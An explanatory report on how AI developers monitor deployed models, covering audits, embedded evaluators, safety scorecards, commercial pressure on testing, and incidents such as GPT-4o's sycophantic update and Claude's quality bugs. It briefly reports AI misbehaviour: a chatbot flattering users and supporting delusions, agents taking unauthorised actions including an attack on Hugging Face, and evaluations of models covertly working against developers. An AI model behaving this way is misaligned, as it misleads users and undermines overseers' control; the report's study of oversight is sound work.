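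This is good evidence that a developer can learn a lot about how people use its product without having staff read their messages. It is weaker evidence about rare harms, because a million conversations is only a tenth of a day's use for the hypothetical chatbot handling ten million a day, and dropping small groups to protect privacy can remove the cases a safety team would most like to see. The 94% figure measures how well Clio recovers topics, and a developer can identify a conversation's topic correctly but still misjudge whether the answer was harmful. The main sample came from the free and Pro versions, so it could not show what businesses were doing with the model through their own software.

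Anthropic designed Clio, ran it, tested it and chose which results to publish. The study describes its method openly, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis because they don't have the conversations. To check a claim of this kind, somebody outside the responsible team has to see the records.

### An auditor inside the company

That person could still be an employee. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in 2023 that leading AI developers need an internal audit function, a team that checks whether the company's risk management works. Such teams are common at large companies in other industries. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

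If such a team reports to the developer's chief executive, it will probably get quick cooperation, but the person who decides its budget also wants the next model to launch on time. If it reports to the board, it has more freedom to deliver bad news, provided the directors understand it. The developer can use its own staff, who know the systems, or hire an outside firm, which may bring specialists the developer lacks. It must also decide whether the auditors can choose their own subjects. A team that examines only what managers suggest might have confirmed the 99.9% figure for coding agents without asking about the training runs.

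Schuett thinks an internal audit team could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and give whistleblowers someone to contact. He concedes that this may not be enough. Internal auditors normally report in private, so the public benefits only if the board acts on what they report. Internal audit is neither new nor especially expensive, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for it in a 2025 study of safety frameworks by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Some of those seven may have internal auditors but not mention them in their frameworks.

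### How sure an auditor can be

Outside auditors differ greatly in how much they see, so two reports that both use the word "audit" may deserve very different amounts of trust. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are meant to make the difference clear. Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every use of its best model with tools. Applied to that claim, the four levels would work roughly as follows:

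- **Level 1:** The auditor examines one particular system and depends heavily on information from the company. It could conclude that the monitoring works as the company describes, if the company has described the system accurately.
- **Level 2:** The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at the organisation as a whole. It could compare records from several teams and conclude that the count of monitored uses is probably right.
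- **Level 3:** The auditor takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems and procedures. It could say with more confidence that no team runs the model without monitoring.
- **Level 4:** The auditor can rule out significant deception. It could exclude the possibility that the company was running the model on computers it had kept hidden.

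Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for advanced AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The upper two levels are still out of reach, so no auditor can currently guarantee that a leading developer hasn't deceived it about something important. This may not matter much for most purposes. For example, a Level 2 audit would probably have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover all uses with tools, because OpenAI wasn't hiding this from its own staff.

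The proposal covers four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. To assess them, auditors would need access to model internals, training records, computing budgets and staff, with more access for higher levels of assurance. The auditors would also have to set their own criteria, since a company could otherwise choose ones it already meets.

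Auditors' pay is a harder problem when the developers they audit choose and pay them. A small firm that gets 40% of its income from one developer would have reason to fear losing that client over a harsh report, even if nobody mentioned the possibility. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, people to wait before moving between auditors and developers, and contracts to be standardized so that companies can't shop around for lenient terms. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and a body that audits the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. A later section covers experiments on how payment affects auditors' findings.

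Several of the paper's contributors work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which assess AI models and would gain work or influence if developers followed the paper's advice. The paper recommends that auditors disclose this kind of interest. The interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and the paper notes that contributors do not speak for their employers.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

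All three organisations now have agreements with OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic had already made the same pledge, and METR published its November review of automated research there, described earlier, as part of a wider assessment. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are the three organisations and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

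| Organisation | What it will examine | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Narrower than METR's own proposal; the two have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring |
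| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

This is much more work than OpenAI's earlier trial of the idea. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11. The two researchers together spent about one and a half person-months on this, compared with 24 for Apollo's team alone.

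The terms have also improved somewhat. In the summer trial, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws they found in the safeguards it had in use, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Under the newer terms, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will be able to explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand that it cut a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable.

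Even so, Apollo's researchers work under restrictions that few employees face. OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods, and chooses which staff it can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

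Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that she considers these conversations important because staff can tell an assessor what it has missed. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. Zvi welcomes the four projects but argues that none of them does an embedded evaluator's main job of checking whether the company follows its own safety rules.

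OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access deep and said it included some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. AI companies in general worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, which is reasonable when the same few organisations work for several of them.

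These replies justify some restrictions. A company can protect its trade secrets by keeping the assessors' computers on its premises, as OpenAI did in the summer. Secrecy seems a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which of its staff the assessors meet. The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept its promise of access like an employee's, but the first phase began two months after the pledge, and more may follow.

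The four also differ in independence. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's staff, which Zvi thinks makes the arrangement look a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. By the definitions used here, Goodfire's project is closer to outside help with safety than to an audit. OpenAI's protocols do include waiting periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

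OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, which is their most important limit as a check on reviews after deployment. Even if thorough, they won't show how much of the public's use OpenAI monitors or whether it reviews old models often enough. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so other signatories may copy its scope as well as its methods.

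### Scorecards

Outsiders can grade what a company publishes. The SaferAI study graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, 780 assessments in all, the researchers published a score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

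In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the business AI company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could triple their scores without developing new practices. The paper places continuous monitoring under "risk treatment", where the median was 21%. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unidentified risks, although finding them is one of the main reasons to monitor a system after release.

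The study grades companies' written commitments and acknowledges that their practice may differ. A developer with excellent monitoring but a vague framework would therefore score badly. The study checks whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and some of the scoring is subjective. The scores are also somewhat out of date because Anthropic and OpenAI have since published new documents.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI companies on how much they disclose. Its 2025 edition used 100 indicators, including new ones on usage data and monitoring. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. The index also found that companies were especially secretive about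 how people use their models after release and with what effects, which fits the gaps in the table at the start of this section.

A company can also score higher on disclosure while monitoring less. If one developer reports that it monitors 5% of its traffic and another monitors 50% without telling anyone, the first gets the better transparency score. It deserves that score because outsiders can at least criticise the 5%, but a customer who took the score as a measure of safety would choose the developer that monitors less.

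The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, comes closer to grading what companies do. A panel of experts grades each company in six areas, using public documents, test results and companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. The wider range of evidence is an advantage, but combining it into one letter grade makes it hard to tell whether a company lost marks for weak monitoring or for something unrelated.

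If a developer quietly halved the share of conversations it monitors, its SaferAI score would stay the same as long as the developer's framework did. Its transparency score would change only if it had previously published the share and now stopped. The Future of Life Institute's panel might notice if the company admitted the change in the institute's survey, or if the change led to a public failure. An internal auditor or an evaluator with access to the records could find the cut directly if someone had asked them to look at customers' use.

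## What insiders and practitioners say about pressure

People who work at a developer may notice an unannounced cut in monitoring that would not show up on a scorecard. Some have talked to journalists, signed a public letter, or told government researchers what gets in the way of their work. They have said much more about tests before release than about reviews of products already in use.

### How fast the business is growing

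Some of OpenAI's figures come from the company and others from anonymous sources. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from over 900 million in February 2026 to over 1.2 billion in December, according to company data that Bloomberg reported and Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) relayed. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which combines subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use, was about $24 billion in March and over $40 billion in August, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* (2026). It was close to $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article, puts the November figure nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook.

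Anthropic's figures are firmer because it gave them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives revenue for the first two quarters of 2026, and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives $33.24 billion for the first nine months. Subtracting the first two quarters from the nine-month total leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter.

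| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest | Basis for the latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | Over 900 million (February) | Over 1.2 billion (December) | Company data |
| ChatGPT paying subscribers | 50 million (February) | Over 100 million (December) | Company data |
| OpenAI annualized revenue | About $24 billion (March) | Close to $50 billion (end of September) | Chief financial officer, on the record |
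| OpenAI annualized revenue | Over $40 billion (August) | $50 billion (end of November) | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic quarterly revenue | $4.7 billion (January–March) | About $17 billion (July–September) | Regulatory filings |

In the earlier inspection model, a third more users would shorten the best interval between reviews of ChatGPT by about 13%. If use of Claude had grown as fast as Anthropic's revenue, Claude's best interval would have nearly halved between the first quarter and the third. But revenue is only a rough guide to use. Benzinga reports that prices for leading US models fell by almost a quarter in the weeks after mid-July, so a dollar bought more use in August than in June.

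There is also more to review. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and it released GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 by the end of November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day before it set a price range for its shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more changes that matter for safety, but a person or an automated system still has to identify the ones that do.

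Both companies have committed to spending heavily on computing. Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. A restriction that holds down sales for a few months hurts a company with such commitments more than one that could cut its costs to match. The pressure may be greater on a company that has missed its sales targets, as OpenAI has, than on one that is growing quickly.

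Reviewing more traffic can also cost a developer money, because it will find more customers who break its terms of service and lose their revenue if it bans them. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from such customers, which would be roughly $1.7–2.3 billion over nine months. Some were probably rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to stop them.

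### Less time to test before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a newer and more capable model. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). People involved said that tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* argued that this was the time for more caution.

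OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Whether automation can make up for the lost months depends on the test. Suppose specialists need eight weeks on average to discover a hidden ability, and are equally likely to discover it in any week. They have a 96% chance of finding it in six months, but a 12% chance in one week. Automation would have to make their search 26 times faster to close the gap. That seems achievable for a test in which software asks a model thousands of questions and marks the answers. It seems less plausible for a test in which a biologist has to think of a new way to ask for help with a virus.

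The comparison with GPT-4 may be a little unfair to OpenAI. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, while o3 followed o1, a similar model that OpenAI had already tested, so some of that work probably carried over. A company that releases several models a year could also spend less time on each one without spending less time overall.

Outsiders could check one complaint without having to trust the people who made it. OpenAI had said it would test for misuse by fine-tuning special versions of its models, for example to see how much help they could give with biological weapons. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI said no standard required such tests for every model, and that it followed best practice and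 documented what it did. Faster software doesn't explain why OpenAI left out a test, so the omission is better evidence of less thorough testing than the number of days spent on it.

Another complaint was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that it later changed. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. That may be true, but outsiders can't compare the two.

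The Washington Post had similarly reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's main tests for catastrophic risks into a single week before the launch that May, and invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team that ran the tests confirmed that the schedule had been tight, but said the team had completed the tests and was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners.

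Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment research, left in the same month as that launch and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cited his complaint after the Financial Times report. Leike knew first-hand how OpenAI treated his team, but that team did long-term research and did not review ChatGPT.

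All of this testimony is about testing before release, which affects later reviews only indirectly. If long tests caught 90% of faults and short ones caught 70%, three times as many faults would reach the public after short tests. A developer that shortens its tests so needs better monitoring after release to keep its system as safe as before.

### Decisions about products already in use

Reporting on ChatGPT is more directly about review after deployment. A New York Times investigation in November 2025 drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that the company released the overly flattering GPT-4o update in the spring of 2025, despite doubts among staff, after trials showed that people came back to it more often.

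In October, OpenAI released an update that it said sharply reduced bad responses to people in distress. In the weeks that followed, according to the investigation, ChatGPT head Nick Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange", and the company set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

This is unusually direct evidence that a safety correction can lose a company users, and that managers can notice the loss within weeks. It doesn't show that OpenAI weakened the correction to win those users back, and the company went on to widen its standard tests. But when a test result is ambiguous, a manager with a target for daily use has a reason to prefer the interpretation that leaves the product unchanged. Advertising may strengthen that reason, because it usually earns more when people use a product for longer. OpenAI started ChatGPT's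 advertising business in 2026, and its annualized revenue is already $3 billion.

In May 2025 NPR obtained internal documents on Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews, which cover changes to services such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it went to users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and almost immediately receives a decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done so. These reviews come before each change to products that billions of people already use, so they belong somewhere between testing before release and review after it.

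Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, would still have people handle new and complex questions, and would audit the automated decisions. The documents suggested that it was also considering automating decisions on sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees worried that product teams, which Meta rewards for launching quickly, would end up judging their own work.

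Suppose Meta had 1,000 reviews a month and automated 900 of them. If it kept the same reviewers, each remaining case could get ten times as much attention, and reviews might become more thorough where it matters most. If it moved 90% of the reviewers to other work, the hard cases would get no more attention than before, and no person would review a risky change that the software wrongly classed as routine. NPR obtained a plan, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

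### What practitioners told the government

CAISI's three workshops in April and May 2025 directly addressed AI systems already in use. The first two were invitation-only, with 33 federal specialists at one and 26 outside experts at the other. The third had 157 participants. Rao and colleagues give the total as "over 250", but the three counts add up to 216.

CAISI's staff took nearly word-for-word notes instead of recording the sessions, and collected comments from chat logs and shared documents. Two reviewers then sorted every statement by theme, using themes drawn from the statements, and separated neglected areas from known obstacles and unanswered questions. This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of problems exist. It can't show how common they are, because CAISI reports how many statements fell into each category of monitoring but not how many people complained of competitive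 pressure.

Most of the complaints about competition concerned incentives. One participant described a habit of moving fast and breaking things even in high-stakes fields. Others said that neither rules nor incentives gave developers and deployers enough reason to worry about harm to people. They also said that monitoring needed customers' support because customers otherwise had no reason to pay for it. Some also pointed to a lack of incentives to report incidents. These complaints fit the earlier model in which a developer bears only part of the harm.

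Participants repeatedly raised cost. They said organisations might avoid thorough monitoring because it is expensive, especially for AI agents that work on long tasks or systems that need a person to check the results. They also had trouble hiring qualified staff, and one warned that a shortage of experts could leave an organisation with blind spots and too much confidence. Some obstacles were unrelated to competition. One participant complained of waiting months for permission to start a simple field study, which suggests that internal bureaucracy can delay checks as much as a launch date can.

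Participants described trying to keep human checks going while a product spread to new users and places. They asked how far one model could take over judging another's answers. Companies that buy AI had a similar problem because their suppliers kept adding features, and the buyers had to work out whether they could monitor each one before switching it on. A developer's fast releases can therefore use up its customers' capacity for review as well as its own.

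Participants had no agreed answer on cadence, CAISI's word for how often to monitor. They asked whether monitoring should follow a schedule or respond to events, how often to re-evaluate a system, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" One of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed also raises the questions of when a developer should stop re-evaluating a model and whether it may stop once a more powerful one is available. The EU's Code partly permits this by limiting scheduled updates to a developer's most capable models.

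In principle, a developer can use the inspection formula to set its inspection interval, but only if it has measured the formula's inputs. The participants were still asking whether anyone had established a performance baseline. Without one, a company can't easily show that its interval is too long or prove a manager who wants to save money wrong.

The workshops have an important weakness as evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. Many participants at the largest one knew the problems of monitoring well but had not seen how a leading developer reviews its models. About 84 described themselves as academic researchers, 42 as deployers or distributors of AI, 39 as outside evaluators and 24 as providers of computing or model hosting, with some choosing more than one role.

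### The employees' letter

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* within about a day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the means to slow automated AI development. It warns that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

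In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list from July 28. It has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's revenue per employee implies a staff of a little over 5,000, so roughly a tenth of the company had signed by then. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or not got round to it.

The letter is good evidence that many employees, including some of the most senior, believe competition would put a company that slowed down alone at a disadvantage. It does not show that any review missed anything, because it is about how fast companies build new models and does not mention checks on old ones. The signatories included heads of safety, but also a recruiter and an account executive, who probably had little to do with safety reviews.

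They also disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for the ability to brake, not for a pause, and that its supporters differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared rapid growth in AI's intelligence to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

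Timing and company interest may also have affected the list. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, when worry was high. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter was not purely a staff protest against employers. A chief executive who says that no company can slow down alone is also explaining why his own hasn't. However, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work on their own later in the year.

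Anthropic has since told investors much the same thing. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless Claude helps build its own successors, and as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. He thinks Anthropic plays down what it would sacrifice for safety. That could reflect the company's real priorities or the way lawyers write for prospective investors.

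### Reasons to keep reviews strong

Some commercial incentives favour careful review. More than half of Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. A bank that uses Claude to write software can demand evidence that the model is reliable, and can take a large contract elsewhere after a serious failure. Business customers care most about harms that would affect them, such as leaked data or broken code. They have less reason to ask whether the model helps a stranger commit fraud.

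Liability may have a wider effect, because a listed company that hides a known problem can be sued by its shareholders as well as by the people it harmed. That gives its directors a reason to want honest reviews. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and the first warns that the company's models have behaved in unintended ways and may take harmful actions nobody directed. But a general warning like this can also protect the company, because investors can't easily claim they weren't told.

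Anthropic's structure gives its leaders some room to resist shareholders. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance investors' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, so outside investors can't force them to cut spending on safety. The founders still have money at stake, and each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering.

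Governments have also imposed delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while the company dealt with export controls, and that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. If a thorough review helps a developer avoid such an order, the time it takes seems small by comparison. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws criticised the companies' "rush" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) and asked them to coordinate on a slower pace.

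A public failure can also change what leaders think is worth paying for. Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Investors seem to have been less concerned. Anthropic raised $81 billion that autumn in the largest public offering ever, and by December its shares were 45% above their listing price. The year's incidents might have kept the shares from rising further, but they had no obvious effect on the price.

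### How far to trust the witnesses

| Account | Who spoke | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post on GPT-4o, 2024 | People familiar with the launch, and a member of the testing team | Before release |
| Financial Times on o3, 2025 | Eight people familiar with the matter | Before release |
| NPR on Meta, 2025 | Internal documents, with current and former employees | Before changes to products in use |
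| CAISI workshops, 2025 | 216 or more practitioners, all anonymous in the report | After release |
| New York Times on ChatGPT, 2025 | More than 40 current and former employees | Mostly after release |
| Employees' letter, 2026 | 1,134 signatories on the first day, 867 of them named | Development of new models |

The people who talk to reporters are not a random sample. If 300 people at a company work on safety and 5% of them are unhappy, a reporter can find 15 critical sources even if the other 285 think the reviews are excellent. Selection can also hide criticism. Employees of a trillion-dollar company may stay silent to protect the value of their shares, and the staff who know most about a weak review may be the ones responsible for it.

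Anonymity makes both problems harder to judge. It protects people who could lose their jobs, and some of these accounts would not exist without it, but readers can't tell whether an unnamed source ran the tests or only heard about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave his name, told the Financial Times that the companies were "all in a rush", but he had left OpenAI a year earlier and so had not seen the tests of o3 from the inside. Even on the July letter, which Anthropic's chief executive signed, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

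City AM, The Decoder and Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, all repeated the Financial Times story about shortened safety tests without adding independent witnesses, so they count as one report. The Washington Post's account adds evidence because it concerns a different model. Admissions deserve more weight when they come from people who had a reason to deny the problem, such as the OpenAI tester who confirmed that the GPT-4o schedule had been tight.

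The missing baseline is the hardest problem to fix. "Six months" and "days" describe two models, two years apart, and OpenAI has not published the expert hours, number of attempts or faults found for either. For reviews after release, there aren't even two figures to compare. An employee who says the company used to check ChatGPT more carefully may well be right, but may also be remembering a time when it had a tenth as many users and far fewer ways to go wrong.

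## What incidents show about detection and response

An incident usually leaves dated records, whereas an employee may misremember how carefully a company used to check its product. The records can show when the problem began, when the developer noticed it, when it stopped the harm and when it told the public. Most of the dates come from the companies' own accounts. Two of the cases here involved products used by millions of people. The others arose in testing or internal use, when developers' AI agents took unauthorised actions outside the company.

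### A chatbot that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

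OpenAI trains each update by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. This update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

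OpenAI did review the update. The new version generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, judging by how their ratings, preferences and usage patterns compared with those of other users.

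OpenAI's staff also talk to each new model before its release, in sessions they call "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but it had no launch test for it.

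OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results from the user trial against a vague sense of unease. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, which fits the New York Times report, discussed earlier, that they had come back more often. OpenAI later said the launch was the wrong call.

The trial needed a different measure, such as whether the model still disagreed with users who were wrong. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because if people enjoy flattery, asking more of them only gives a more precise estimate of how much they enjoy it.

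After the launch, OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints, including that the model supported delusions. The people most at risk may have been the least likely to complain, because someone whose delusion a chatbot supports may think it is working well.

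OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality would count as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was indirect and the A/B test results were good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer a new version to volunteers first. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it had expected people to notice little difference. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

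These rules directly address the decision that went wrong, but they allow managers to block a launch without requiring them to. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process, and it did not add emotional reliance to its standard tests until that October.

### A month of worse answers from Claude

Anthropic's main product incident of 2025 affected quality, not safety, but it shows how monitoring can miss a change in a live product. In August and early September, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The bugs were in the systems that run the models. The models themselves had not changed, so retesting them before release could not have found the bugs.

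On August 5, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got many bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

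From August 25, a second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third bug, which Anthropic dates to August 25 in one place and August 26 in another, sometimes kept a model from choosing the most likely next word. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden this bug until Anthropic removed the fix, believing it had solved the underlying problem.

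Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August as complaints became more frequent. When complaints spiked on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. It rolled back the change that caused the second bug on September 2. It began deploying a fix for the first bug on September 4, which reached every cloud platform by September 18. It rolled back the change behind the third bug on September 4 for one model and on September 12 for another. In *Model output quality* (2025), a log of public notices, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

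The company's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A bug that affects few requests also barely changes the average score. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of a test's questions, and a bug cuts that to 60% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall pass rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. The result of a 1,000-question test typically varies by more than a point by chance, so the developer would need about 250,000 questions to detect the fall clearly. If the bug affects 16% of requests, the pass rate falls by 3.2 points, and 1,000 questions would probably be enough. In both cases, the test has to run on the servers that customers are using.

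Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also developed tests that distinguish better between working and broken versions, and added a check for unexpected characters. Its privacy rules had made the investigation harder because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. Anthropic promised to build better tools for investigating complaints without weakening those rules.

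Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. That may well be true, but growth probably made the bugs harder to avoid. The company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, partly to have enough capacity, and has to check each change on all of them. Two of the bugs involved methods that made the model run faster. Anthropic replaced one of these methods with an exact one and accepted a small loss in efficiency.

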